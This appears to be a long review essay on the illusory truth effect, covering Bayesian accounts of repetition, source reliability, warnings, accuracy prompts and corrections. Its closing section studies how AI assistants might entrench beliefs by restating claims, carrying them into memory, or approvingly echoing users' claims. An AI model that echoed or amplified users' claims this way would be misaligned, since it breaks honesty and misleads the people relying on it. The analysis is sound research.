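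A repeated statement is stronger evidence when its source finds and drops its errors. Suppose a newspaper follows up true and false stories at the same rate, except that it discovers one false story in five soon after printing and never mentions it again. Of the stories that would otherwise get a follow-up, all the true ones and 80 per cent of the false ones still do. The likelihood ratio of a follow-up is therefore 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, which raises a reader's belief from 70 per cent to about 74. If the paper finds no more errors after that, later follow-ups have a ratio of 1 and belief stays at 74 per cent. An ordinary newspaper that drops some of its false stories can thus produce both a small gap in belief between new and repeated statements and a plateau below certainty. This reasoning justifies trusting repeats only from sources that correct themselves.

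Under the formula, repeats from a source that is indifferent to truth (α = 1) carry no information, and each repeat from a source that prefers falsehoods (α < 1) should lower belief. Orchinik and colleagues therefore predict that the illusory truth effect will shrink or reverse when the source is unreliable, and in their experiments it did shrink.

### Is ease of processing a reliable sign?

People in experiments seem to respond to how easily they take a statement in, without reckoning up sources or draws. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend that habit. They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, for whom a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they set "often enough" at anything better than the 50 per cent of a coin toss. Their argument covers only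 statements that a person has already met. For these, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They assume that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then the same number, which cancels, and what remains is

P(true | fluent) = P(true)

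The chance that a fluent statement is true is the share of truths among the statements the person has heard or read. If that share is above one half, the statement is more likely true than false.

Reber and Unkelbach then ask how often people would be right if they relied on fluency as much as they actually do. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, participants judged about 60 per cent of repeated statements true. Suppose 90 of every 100 fluent statements are true. If people call 60 per cent of both the true and the false statements true, they judge 54 of the 90 true statements and 4 of the 10 false ones correctly, so they are right 58 per cent of the time. They would be right 50 per cent of the time if half of the statements were true, and 46 per cent if only 30 per cent were.

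A reader who called every fluent statement true would be right 90 per cent of the time in the same world, far more often than 58 per cent. Reber and Unkelbach explain the shortfall by probability matching, people's tendency to choose an option about as often as it turns out correct instead of always choosing the one most likely to be correct. But people who matched would answer "true" 90 per cent of the time and be right 82 per cent of the time, so matching can't account for most of the gap. Participants probably did not assume that 90 per cent of the trivia statements in a psychology experiment were true.

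A deeper weakness is that fluency contributes nothing to the argument's conclusion. If true and false statements are equally likely to be fluent, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1. The reader believes a fluent statement with 90 per cent confidence because 90 per cent of statements are true, and should believe a new statement from the same sources just as firmly. The argument therefore cannot justify rating repeated statements as truer than new ones. Reber and Unkelbach accept that their analysis does not justify disbelief in new statements, and say that a formal treatment would have to include all possible statements as well as those a person has encountered.

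One of their reviewers supposed that one possible statement in 1,000 is true, that a third of the true ones are fluent and that one in 1,000 of the false ones is. A fluent statement then has about a 25 per cent chance of being true. By Goldman's standard, believing it is unjustified because it is probably false. Yet fluency in this example is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 333, and raises the chance of truth from 0.1 per cent to 25 per cent. Whether repeated statements are mostly true is a separate question from whether repetition is evidence of truth, and either can hold without the other.

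The table below uses invented numbers. In the first row, true and false statements are repeated equally often. In the other two, 30 per cent of true statements and 20 per cent of false ones are repeated, so the likelihood ratio of a repeat is 1.5.

| Share of statements that are true | Likelihood ratio of a repeat | Belief in a statement that did not recur | Belief in a statement that did |
|---|---|---|---|
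| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 89% | 93% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 27% | 39% |

A reader should rate repeated statements as more likely to be true only where the ratio is above 1. In the bottom row, the reader should rate them higher but still think most of them are false.

Reber and Unkelbach's main reason to expect a ratio above 1 is that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. Their example is the height of the Cheops pyramid, which they give as 138.75 metres and which could be misstated in many plausible ways. The argument depends less on how reliable the sources are than on how widely their errors vary. Suppose each source gives the right height only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise one of ten wrong heights, all equally common. To a reader with no idea of the answer, a figure heard once has a 30 per cent chance of being right. A figure heard from two separate sources has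 a 65 per cent chance, because two people seldom give the same wrong number. So repetition can be good evidence even when the sources are usually wrong. Errors copied from a shared guidebook would be an exception, which Reber and Unkelbach allow for when they say that truths should prevail "unless a specific falsehood is established."

Their other evidence concerns how many statements are true. Speakers generally try to say what they believe, and a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and on a professionally reviewed site found inaccuracies in under 2 per cent of cases on both. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, also relies on the observation that most Americans' news is overwhelmingly true. But a high share of truths does not make repeats informative. To show that they are, someone would have to count how often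 true and false claims recur in what people read. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that no direct evidence shows how many true and false statements people encounter, and counting recurrences would be harder still.

They also name settings where their condition fails. Advertisers and political campaigners repeat claims because repetition works, and an authoritarian government can repeat falsehoods and suppress the truth so that nobody becomes familiar with it. In these settings, the likelihood ratio of a repeat may well fall below 1. Opinions are a further difficulty. People who live in a monarchy may often hear that monarchy is a good form of government, but there is no fact to check this against, as there is for a claim about a pyramid's height.

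### Repetition as biased memory

Unlike the accounts so far, which treat repetition as possible evidence, Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, treats it as a distortion in how readers gather evidence. In this model, readers cannot work out exactly how likely someone would be to make a claim if it were true or false, so they estimate this from a handful of examples that come to mind. Emotional, recent and often-repeated claims come to mind more easily. The model assumes that repetition adds log(1 + *r*) to a claim's weight in memory, where *r* is the number of repeats. Nine repeats add 2.3 and 27 add 3.3, but this diminishing effect follows from the assumed formula and is not a finding.

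The direction of the effect is unclear too. Madhyastha argues that repetition inflates the estimated probability that someone would make the claim if it were *false*, and that this makes the reader believe it. By Bayes' rule, a higher probability of hearing the claim when it is false should make the reader doubt it. The data don't settle this, because they contain no repeated exposures. In one data set of fact-checked political statements, Madhyastha's stand-in for repetition was the number of times fact-checkers had rated the speaker's statements false. In another, it was how short the claim was. Madhyastha describes the paper as work in progress.

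### Repeats that an experimenter chose

The main objection to calling the illusory truth effect rational is that the evidence for it comes from experiments in which repetition carries no information about truth. Researchers rotate which statements are repeated, so true statements are no more likely to be repeated than false ones, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Participants who rate the repeated statements as truer are therefore making a mistake, however well the same habit serves them elsewhere. Orchinik and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory repetition "may be meaningfully different" and call for field studies.

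Defenders reply that participants do not know about the rotation and apply a rule of thumb that has served them in ordinary life, where repeated statements are more often true. This is a fair reply, but it changes "rational" from a description of the rating someone gives in an experiment to a description of the habit, judged over a lifetime of reading. The defence also then depends on how often true and false claims are repeated outside the laboratory, which nobody has counted.

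There is some evidence that people adjust the habit when conditions change, but they adjust it less than a Bayesian reader would. In Unkelbach's training experiments, participants learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, however, repetition raised acceptance of known falsehoods even among people who had heard that only 25 or 30 per cent of the statements were true. In the credible-source model, a source that is right 30 per cent of the time, with as many truths as falsehoods to choose from, has an α of about 0.43, so each repeat should have cut the odds that a statement was true by more than half.

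Time is also a problem for all of these models. A piece of evidence should count as much after a month as after a minute, but the gap Henderson and colleagues measured shrank by about four fifths over that period. The models can easily include forgetting, since readers can't count a showing they no longer remember. But the gap was largest in the immediate test, when readers were best placed to know that both showings came from the same list.

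## Does it matter who repeats the statement?

A reader who follows Bayes' rule should be more convinced by three people who each looked into a claim than by one person who posts it three times, and should give little or no weight to a habitual liar. But if repetition works by making a statement easier to process, it should hardly matter who repeats it.

### One person or several

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested this in three experiments with 718 Americans. For each of 36 true events or findings, they collected headlines from four news outlets. For example, one outlet reported that a hacker had tried to poison a Florida city's water supply, and another that federal agents were tracking the hacker down. Participants read headlines about 24 of the events three times each, in random order, and rated how interesting they were. They then rated the truth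 of those 24 events and of 12 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6, without seeing who had shared them.

In the first experiment, half of the repeated headlines kept the same wording and half were reworded each time, including in the test phase. In the second, the wording stayed the same, and photographs showed whether one person had shared the headline three times or three different people had shared it. In the third, either one person repeated a headline word for word or three people each shared a different version, which should look more like three separate reports.

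If ease of perception drives the effect, exact repeats should raise belief most. If ease of understanding drives it, neither the wording nor the number of people repeating the statement should matter. If people take repetition as a sign of agreement, they should believe a headline more when it comes in several wordings or from several people. Pillai and Fazio expected exact repeats to raise belief most in the first experiment and made no prediction about the comparison in the other two.

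| Experiment | Participants | New headlines | Repeated: one wording or one person | Repeated: several wordings, several people or both | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 | 8.40 |
| Second | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 9.33 |
| Third | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 | 12.16 |

Repetition raised average ratings by 0.13 to 0.20 points, whatever the wording and however many people shared the headline. The Bayes factors favour no difference between the two kinds of repetition, but they depend on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis allows for. Pillai and Fazio used the default setting, which puts half its probability on differences of more than 0.7 standard deviations, so a tiny real difference could also have produced a Bayes factor favouring no difference. The confidence intervals are more informative, and in the second and third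 experiments they exclude any advantage for three people of more than 0.08 points, which is under two percentage points if the scale runs evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

Neither of the simpler Bayesian models fits these ratings. The uninformative-repetition model predicts no rise, and the independent-sources model predicts a much larger one than participants showed. New headlines in the second experiment averaged 53 per cent on the converted scale. If three people independently shared a headline and each was right only 57 per cent of the time, a reader should end up at about 73 per cent. Participants reached 56 per cent. A rise that small would be justified if each person were right about 51 per cent of the time.

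Participants could reasonably distrust strangers on social media, which would justify believing a headline shared by three people no more than one shared three times by the same person. When Pillai and Fazio asked participants in the third experiment why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5 per cent mentioned that the sharers believed them or thought them accurate. Someone who expects people to share headlines for fun learns little from seeing three of them do it. But this distrust would not explain why three posts by one stranger also raised belief.

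Participants also had a poor idea of how many people had shared each headline, although Pillai and Fazio had told them to pay attention to this. In the second experiment, their average guess was 1.92 people when the right answer was one and 2.11 when it was three, so most of them could hardly have used the number of sources in their ratings. Pillai and Fazio therefore looked separately at the 62 people whose guesses best distinguished the two kinds of headline, and they also rated both kinds alike (3.88 for one person and 3.90 for three). This check is weaker than it looks, because each participant guessed for only four headlines of each kind, so some of the 62 were probably just lucky.

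Repetition also made the headlines seem more popular. Participants in the third experiment estimated that 56 per cent of social media users would believe a new headline and 60 per cent a repeated one. Again, it made no difference whether one person or three had shared it. Pillai and Fazio note that Weaver and colleagues found a similar result for opinions in 2007.

In a study by Connor Desai and colleagues that Pillai and Fazio cite, however, people were more confident in a claim that several independent sources supported than in one that a single source kept repeating. Those participants read a series of articles on one topic and could compare them directly. Pillai and Fazio's participants saw unrelated headlines between repetitions, as they would in a news feed, and had to remember that different sources had agreed.

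### When the speaker is a liar

The strangers in the photographs gave participants no particular reason for distrust, but Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) did in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*. They attributed trivia statements to named speakers and told participants that the speakers of one sex were lying. Someone who later remembers that a liar made a statement should reject it, while someone who finds it familiar but has forgotten the speaker may accept it. Begg and colleagues concluded that memory for the speaker and familiarity with the statement influence belief separately, and that familiarity works automatically.

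Two probabilities are enough to show how researchers can separate the influences. R is the probability that a person remembers whether the speaker was truthful, and F is the probability that they call the statement true when they do not remember:

P("true" | truthful speaker) = R + (1 − R)F

P("true" | lying speaker) = (1 − R)F

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves R. In an invented example, people accept 70 per cent of the truthful speakers' statements, 40 per cent of the liars' and 50 per cent of new ones. R is then 0.3, and F is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Overall, people accept the liars' statements less often than new ones, but when they have forgotten the speaker they accept them 57 per cent of the time, more often than new ones. Comparing only the averages would suggest that the warning had worked and would hide the influence of familiarity.

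The experiments in *Reading is believing* (2011) also compared a reliable source with an unreliable one. Undergraduates rated statements they had read several times as more valid than those they had read once or not at all, regardless of the source. The result was the same whether they learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading its statements. Repetition helped them remember who had made a statement, but they remembered the unreliable source no better than the reliable one.

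In five experiments in Pillai's doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Role of Social Information*, repeating a statement made it more believable whether the repetition came from a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. But the first exposure raised later belief less if its source was untrustworthy, especially when that source was memorable or very unreliable. Distrust therefore seems to protect people mainly when they have it in mind as they first read the statement and can still recall it later. Some of what looks like bad reasoning in these experiments may come from forgetting the source.

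### When most of the surrounding claims are false

Orchinik and colleagues varied the reliability of a whole news feed instead of a single speaker. Participants went through three rounds of 16 headlines and said whether they would like, comment on or share each one. Three true and three false headlines appeared in every round. The other ten in each round appeared only once. For half the participants, nine of these ten were true and one was false, and for the rest the proportions were reversed. The feed was therefore 75 per cent true for one group and 25 per cent true for the other, but half the repeated headlines were true in both. Afterwards, participants rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and colleagues report 4,947 participants in their preprint and 4,966 on a poster.

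Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points in the mostly true feed and by 1.5 points less, or about half a point, in the mostly false feed. Orchinik (2025), announcing the paper on social media, likewise put the effect in the mostly false feed at about a quarter of its size in the mostly true feed. The effect was apparently stronger for false headlines (3.8 points in the mostly true feed) than for true ones (0.8 points), and it shrank for both in the mostly false feed.

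People therefore adjusted in the direction that the credible-source model predicts, but by much less. If the source has as many truths as falsehoods to choose from, each repeat in a feed that is 75 per cent true should triple the odds that a headline is true. Three repeats would raise belief from 50 to 96 per cent. In a feed that is 25 per cent true, they would lower it from 50 to 4 per cent. Belief actually rose in both feeds, on average by 2.0 points in the mostly true one and 0.5 points in the mostly false one.

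Most participants in the mostly false feed showed no illusory truth effect. Orchinik and colleagues report that some lowered their belief in repeated headlines, which they interpret as a different strategy. The first finding adds little information beyond the average effect. Each person rated only six repeated headlines, so individual scores are noisy, and when the average effect is close to zero, about half of the scores will fall at or below zero by chance.

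In the mostly true feed, 90 per cent of the headlines shown once were true, but only half of the repeated ones were. In the mostly false feed, 10 per cent of the headlines shown once were true, and again half of the repeated ones were. Someone who tracked which headlines were true would have learned to trust repeated headlines less than new ones in the mostly true feed and more in the mostly false one. The participants did the opposite. This doesn't show that they were careless, because they would have needed to know which headlines were true to learn the pattern, but it does mean that they weren't responding to how repetition related to truth in the experiment. They seem to have formed a general impression of the feed and used it to decide how much to believe familiar headlines.

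People who go with their first thought made most of this adjustment. Orchinik identified them with the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. These intuitive participants showed a much stronger effect than deliberative ones in the mostly true feed and almost none in the mostly false one, while deliberative participants showed a small effect in both. In his thesis, Orchinik found a related pattern for headlines in general. People who had seen many true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true, and people who had seen many false ones made the reverse mistake. They made these errors quickly, which suggests that the feed had changed their first impressions.

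Another explanation is that seeing many absurd headlines makes people check each one for accuracy, which also shrinks the effect. The results for intuitive participants don't rule this out, since those participants may have been the least careful at the start and so could change the most.

In a second study, Orchinik and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside an invented feed. They showed 2,484 people statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them true, and asked which of the two they trusted to tell the truth on important issues. Trust in the speaker predicted the size of the illusory truth effect better than anything else they measured, including how plausible, familiar, interesting or surprising a statement was. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign trust, and people tend to trust the politician they agree with, so the same result would appear if people simply resisted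 the other side's claims. The study appears on the poster, but the preprint's abstract mentions only the experiment with the two feeds.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no such sensitivity to the setting. They labeled most of the statements in the exposure phase as either advertising or scientific findings, and the effect appeared in both cases. Advertising is a weaker signal than a run of visibly false headlines, because many advertisements are accurate and participants had to infer for themselves that the statements might be unreliable. The difference between Orchinik's two feeds was also only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which a smaller study could easily miss. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that people adjust to every clue about how truthful their surroundings are.

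### Judging the setting without counting the witnesses

People thus seem to respond slightly to how truthful a whole setting is, but hardly at all to how many different people make a particular claim. This may be partly because a reader can form an impression of a feed without remembering any of its headlines, while counting the sources of a claim requires remembering who shared it each time.

The results also conflict less if participants regarded the feed as the source. Pillai and Fazio's participants may have thought that all the headlines came from the researchers, regardless of the photographs shown with them. The credible-source model would then predict no difference between repetition by one person and by three, although it would still predict a much larger rise.

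The simplest explanation is that people judge a headline's truth by how easily they understand it, whoever shares it, without counting sources. They would rely on this ease somewhat less where falsehoods are common, as Schmidt and Heck's participants did.

Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that varies both the truthfulness of the feed and the number of people making each claim. The table shows how each kind of reader should treat a repeated claim compared with a new one.

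| Reader | Mostly true feed, one person | Mostly true feed, three people | Mostly false feed, one person | Mostly false feed, three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts separate witnesses | Rise | Larger rise | Fall | Larger fall |
| Treats the feed as one source that chooses afresh each time | Large rise | Same large rise | Large fall | Same large fall |
| Relies on ease, less so where falsehoods are common | Small rise | Same small rise | Smaller rise or none | Same as for one person |

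The experimenters would also have to separate forgetting from poor reasoning. In the test phase, they could show half of the participants how many people had shared each claim. If those participants gave more credit to claims shared by three people, the others had probably forgotten the number. If they did not, the failure lies in how people use the number. The sharers would need to be people who had checked the claim themselves, since a stranger's repost may deserve no credit.

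To separate trust in a feed from sensitivity to what repetition indicates, researchers would need two more feeds with the same overall share of true claims. True claims would be repeated more often than false ones in the first feed and equally often in the second. After each round, participants would learn which claims had been true. A Bayesian reader would favour repeated claims only in the first feed, while a reader who responded only to each feed's overall reliability would treat the two alike.

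Three showings may be too few for people to notice who keeps repeating a claim. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* uses a design that could help, in which participants rate their confidence in a claim as more and more supporting posts appear in a mock social media feed. An experiment like this would also have to be large. Orchinik and colleagues needed almost 5,000 people to measure a difference of 1.5 points between two feeds, and a difference that depends on both the feed and the number of people repeating the claim would be even harder to detect.

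## What weakens the effect?

Efforts to weaken the effect generally work better when people first read a statement than when they later judge it. A warning that some statements are false helps only if it comes before the first reading, but people who learn exactly which statements were false can use that information later too.

### Judging truth at first reading

In the pooled data of Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.10 when people judged the truth of each statement during the exposure phase (interval −0.03 to 0.23, 78 effect sizes). It was 0.47 when they simply read or listened, and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. The difference remained after adjustment for other features of the studies.

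These averages mostly compare different studies, but *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) compared groups within the same experiment. One group first rated statements for interest, and the other rated them for truth. Both groups then rated the truth of old and new statements. The analysis covered only the false statements, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In the first experiment, 103 people saw falsehoods that most people should be able to recognise. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 2.69 to 2.85 in the group that had rated interest. The group that had rated truth gave new falsehoods 2.74 and repeated ones 2.69, which is not a reliable difference.

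The last two experiments, with 68 and 89 students, ended with a multiple-choice quiz testing which of the relevant facts each person knew. The table gives the average rating of repeated falsehoods minus that of new ones, on a six-point scale.

| Delay before the test | First task | Gap where the person knew the fact | Gap where the person did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rate interest | 0.29 | 0.14 |
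| None | Rate truth | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Two days | Rate interest | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Two days | Rate truth | −0.09 | 0.17 |

Rating statements for truth when first seeing them removed the effect when people knew the relevant fact, but not when they didn't. This fits the idea that being asked about truth prompts people to look for knowledge they would otherwise not use. Thinking longer about a statement doesn't seem to help. Brashier and colleagues cite work in which relating statements to one's own life made the effect larger, and in the pooled data the effect was, if anything, larger when each statement stayed on the screen for more than five seconds.

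Ye and colleagues write that the protection disappears after about two days, citing these experiments and a later study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder. In the experiment with a two-day delay, however, the protection lasted for facts people knew. It may still fade for obscure trivia. Nadarevic and Erdfelder's earlier experiments used ambiguous statements, and the effect was absent at first but clear after a week.

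The pooled figure of 0.10 also needs explaining, because most of the statements behind it were chosen so that people would not know the answer. Some people may remember the rating they gave a few minutes earlier and repeat it, which would leave no gap between old and new statements until they forgot that rating. Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, which could be why their study found so little protection for unknown facts. But memory can't be the whole explanation, since Ye and colleagues note that the reduction remains after researchers control for how well people remember the statements.

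Results for news headlines are similar but less clear. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found that repetition made headlines seem more accurate if people had first rated how interesting they were, but not if they had first rated how true they were. In the first of two experiments, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance, and most of it came from true headlines. Repetition raised the perceived accuracy of true headlines by 0.22 points on a four-point scale after interest ratings and by 0.05 after truth ratings. For false headlines, the gains were 0.07 and 0.02.

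Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, worked with TaskUs, a company that reviews posts for technology firms and employed four of the researchers. The effect appeared even among moderators, who might be expected to judge accuracy out of habit. In the first experiment, 199 of them rated 48.5 per cent of repeated COVID-19 headlines as true, compared with 45.3 per cent of new ones. In later experiments with 239 moderators and about 2,200 members of the public in India and the Philippines, asking participants to rate accuracy when they first saw the headlines removed the effect for false ones. All the tests took place in the same session as the first exposure, after some unrelated questions.

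The prompt evidently has to make people judge each claim, since a general wish to be right does not have the same effect. In Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021), Brashier said that analytic thinkers responded no more than other people to a $1 bonus for accuracy. Judging a claim mainly helps people who know enough to reject it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, raised the question of whether checking obscure claims online or in reference books would give the same protection.

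### General warnings

Asking for a truth rating implies that some statements may be false, but an experimenter can also say so directly. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) warned some participants before the exposure phase that some statements may be false, and did not warn others. Everyone then read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each, without rating them. The table shows how many percentage points repetition added to the share of claims that people later rated as true.

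| Experiment | Delay | No warning | Warning only before the test | Warning before the exposure phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (220 people) | 3 to 6 days | 19 | – | 9 |
| Second (282 people) | 20 minutes | 31 | 34 | 12 |
| Third (404 people) | 20 minutes | – | 27 | 11 |

An early warning cut the effect by more than half, but a late warning alone made no difference. In the second and third experiments, the people who had the early warning also heard it again before the test. It made no difference whether the warning described "some" or "half" of the claims as false.

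The early warning left people's ratings of new claims almost unchanged, so it did not make them doubt everything. It reduced the effect of repetition equally for true and false claims, so it did not help people tell them apart, and it also made them less likely to believe true claims they had seen before. This is a drawback where most claims are true.

Jalbert and colleagues suggest that people normally assume a speaker is telling the truth, and that a warning suspends this assumption. Someone who reads that biking is the first event in a triathlon may then wonder whether it is swimming or running, and those alternatives come to mind again at the test. The warning still halved the effect after several days, when people's memory that the claims came from an unreliable list had faded. This makes it less likely that the warning works simply because people remember the source.

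Ye and colleagues, however, found no reliable benefit from warnings before exposure. The effect was 0.34 with a warning (163 effect sizes) and 0.44 without one (41), and the difference disappeared into the noise once they adjusted for other features of the studies. They call this surprising. There are several reasons why the two results can both be right:

- They had to treat the warning as missing information for 162 of the 366 effect sizes, because the papers did not give the instructions in enough detail, and they filled the gaps with statistical estimates.
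- Many experiments ask people to judge truth in the exposure phase. Once people are doing that, a warning tells them little they don't already know. If a truth rating has already cut the effect to about 0.10, there is hardly anything left for a warning to remove.
- Studies that warn people differ from studies that don't in their statements, delays and tasks, and adjustment corrects for these differences only roughly. Jalbert assigned similar people to each condition.
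- They left out conditions designed to reduce the effect, which may have removed some of the most direct tests of a warning.

The experiments are the better guide for people who read without judging whether statements are true, as most of us do with a news feed. They come from one group of researchers, but the second and third were preregistered and the results were large and consistent. Warning people also doesn't fully substitute for having them judge truth. Brashier and colleagues warned everyone in their first experiment that some statements were false, but the effect disappeared only among people who rated the statements for truth. Those who rated them for interest still showed a small effect.

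Jalbert and colleagues conclude that if warnings matter this much, the usual experiments may understate the effect of repetition when nobody gives a warning, provided that readers do not already distrust the speaker. But many people expect some falsehoods in advertisements or on social media, so it is unclear how much larger the everyday effect would be.

### Signs that a particular claim is false

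A veracity cue attached to a claim, such as a label or a correction, removes the uncertainty that a warning about a whole list leaves over which claims to doubt. When a cue in the exposure phase marked statements as false, the pooled effect was −0.18, so people rated repeated statements slightly *less* true than new ones. The effect was 0.43 without a cue and 0.70 when a cue marked statements as true, although the increase from "true" cues depended on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing data.

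This reversal is modest. A reader who remembered and trusted a sign that a statement was false should rate it close to "definitely false", while −0.18 amounts to between a tenth and a quarter of a point on the usual scales. The average also covers very different kinds of cue, which Ye and colleagues separate in an exploratory analysis:

| Sign that the statement was false | Effect of repetition | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
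|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after the exposure phase or at the start of the test | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |
| Correction straight after each judgement | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
| Unreliable source, such as a speaker who always lies | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that…" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| Label such as "false" | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |

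Corrections worked best, even though the delayed ones came after people had read the claims. Delayed corrections are the exception to the rule that early interventions work better, which makes sense because a correction identifies the specific claim. They may also have an unfair advantage, since people hear them closer to the test and have less time to forget them. With the spread that Hassan and Barber observed, even an effect of −0.90 would only lower a typical rating from about 3.8 to 3.2 on a six-point scale, which is barely on the "false" side.

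The poor result for labels rests on five effect sizes, and the wording of a label probably matters. Ye and colleagues cite work in which a note that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, while a plain "false" eliminated the effect. Brashier and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and others in which tagging some fake news stories as false made the untagged ones seem more accurate. This would be a regular problem for a platform that can check only a fraction of its posts.

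### Interventions at the test

Little seems to weaken the effect once people are judging a repeated claim. In the pooled data, the effect was 0.38 with a warning before the test and 0.37 without one, though for 259 of the 366 effect sizes the papers did not make clear whether people were warned. Limiting how long people could look at each statement during the test made no reliable difference either, which does not fit well with the idea that people rely on familiarity because they are in a hurry.

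Detailed instructions may work better than a general warning. According to Jalbert and colleagues, Nadarevic and Aßfalg found that a general warning before the test did not reduce the effect, but explaining the illusory truth effect and how to avoid it did. The effect can persist even when people get good advice about individual statements. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened although the adviser was described as 100 per cent accurate.

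Ye and colleagues excluded studies that gave veracity cues in the test phase, so their meta-analysis can't settle whether a label works when it appears next to a claim while people judge it. This gap is important because many fact-checking labels appear this way.

### Correcting a false claim without spreading it

Correcting a false claim usually means repeating it, which makes it more familiar, so researchers feared that corrections might backfire. Ye and colleagues consider this less of a concern than researchers once thought, and their averages support that view. On average, people who had read a false claim and then a correction believed it less than a claim they had never seen.

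The form of the correction matters. "Some people dispute that" and "it is unlikely that" are weak signals, so a writer who knows a claim is false should say so plainly. The verdict should come in the same sentence as the claim or before it. If a leaflet lists ten common beliefs about vaccines on the front and the answers on the back, anyone who never turns it over is left with ten familiar claims and no corrections. It also makes sense to give the correct fact, because rating claims for truth protected people only when they knew a fact that contradicted the falsehood. "The fastest land animal is the cheetah, and the claim that it is the leopard is false" gives the reader that fact, and repeating the leopard claim afterwards adds nothing to the correction.

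This advice combines results from separate experiments, and as far as I know, none of them tested all of it together. The experiments on warnings and truth ratings described here also tested people after a week or less, and people had usually encountered each claim only once before the test. A correction may fade from memory faster than the familiarity of the claim it corrects, as the meaning of the first statement apparently did in the experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues.

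Jalbert and colleagues propose reminding users at the top of social media feeds that not everything there is true. Such a reminder might work at first, but users might stop noticing it after seeing it many times. Researchers could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of users every day for several months while repeating the same true and false claims to everyone. Both groups would then rate how true the claims seem, without the reminder in view.

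## Can an AI assistant change beliefs by repeating itself?

A social media feed repeats claims that other people have posted, whereas an AI assistant can produce the repetition itself. It can restate a claim within one conversation, carry the claim into summaries and stored memory, echo a claim the user made, or give the same claim to many users. Laboratory studies of the illusory truth effect are relevant to all of these, but most participants read trivia they had not asked for. Someone who asks an assistant a question wants the answer and may already trust the source.

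### Four ways of repeating a claim

AI assistants often state a claim, explain it and restate it in the same reply, and they may repeat it when answering a follow-up question. In the closest laboratory match, Hassan and Barber had participants read the same statements several times in one session, and belief rose most after the first repeat. Rewording the claim probably wouldn't prevent the effect, since Ye and colleagues found no sign that paraphrasing weakens it.

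Trust weakens the comparison with laboratory studies. Most readers of trivia start out about 50 per cent sure a statement is true, but one answer from a trusted assistant might make a user 85 per cent sure. If a repeat then multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.7, roughly what the laboratory results imply, belief would rise from 85 per cent to between 88 and 91. The same repeat would raise an undecided reader's belief from 50 per cent to between 57 and 63. Someone who asks whether a claim is true has also begun to judge it, which protects people who know the subject, but people often ask assistants about subjects they don't know.

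Many assistants also condense long conversations into summaries and keep notes about a user for later ones. A claim that the assistant first gave with a "perhaps" can come back weeks later without it. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, a 2023 paper, showed that a chatbot's long-term memory could keep false statements and bring them up later. The most relevant evidence on how such repeats affect belief is an experiment in which Fazio, Pillai and Patel sent people trivia by text message over 15 days and found that repetition raised belief there too. The experiment does not apply when the assistant uses a stored note without showing it to the user. A wrong note can still distort the assistant's advice, but the user has not read the claim again, so it has not become easier to process.

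By the time an assistant repeats a user's claim, the user has already produced it from memory. Ozubko and Fugelsang found that people gave more weight to claims they had recalled than to claims they had just read, so typing the claim may have some effect before any reply arrives. Nobody agreed with the participants in the laboratory, however, while an assistant that repeats a claim approvingly seems to offer a second opinion. Belief could increase because of that apparent agreement rather than because the claim feels familiar. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" deserves its own diagnosis, proposes the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for exchanges in which the user shapes the model's replies and the replies shape the user's beliefs. This is a hypothesis, which the paper contrasts with the mostly one-way influence it attributes to social media feeds.

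An assistant may state a false claim only once to each of a million people, but they can encounter it again when a friend or an article passes on what the assistant wrote. People believed a headline equally whether one person or three had shared it, so they probably wouldn't discount the claim because both encounters trace back to the same assistant. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found that a repeat added four percentage points to the share of "true" answers. If that carried over and all million people encountered the claim again, about 40,000 more of them would believe it.

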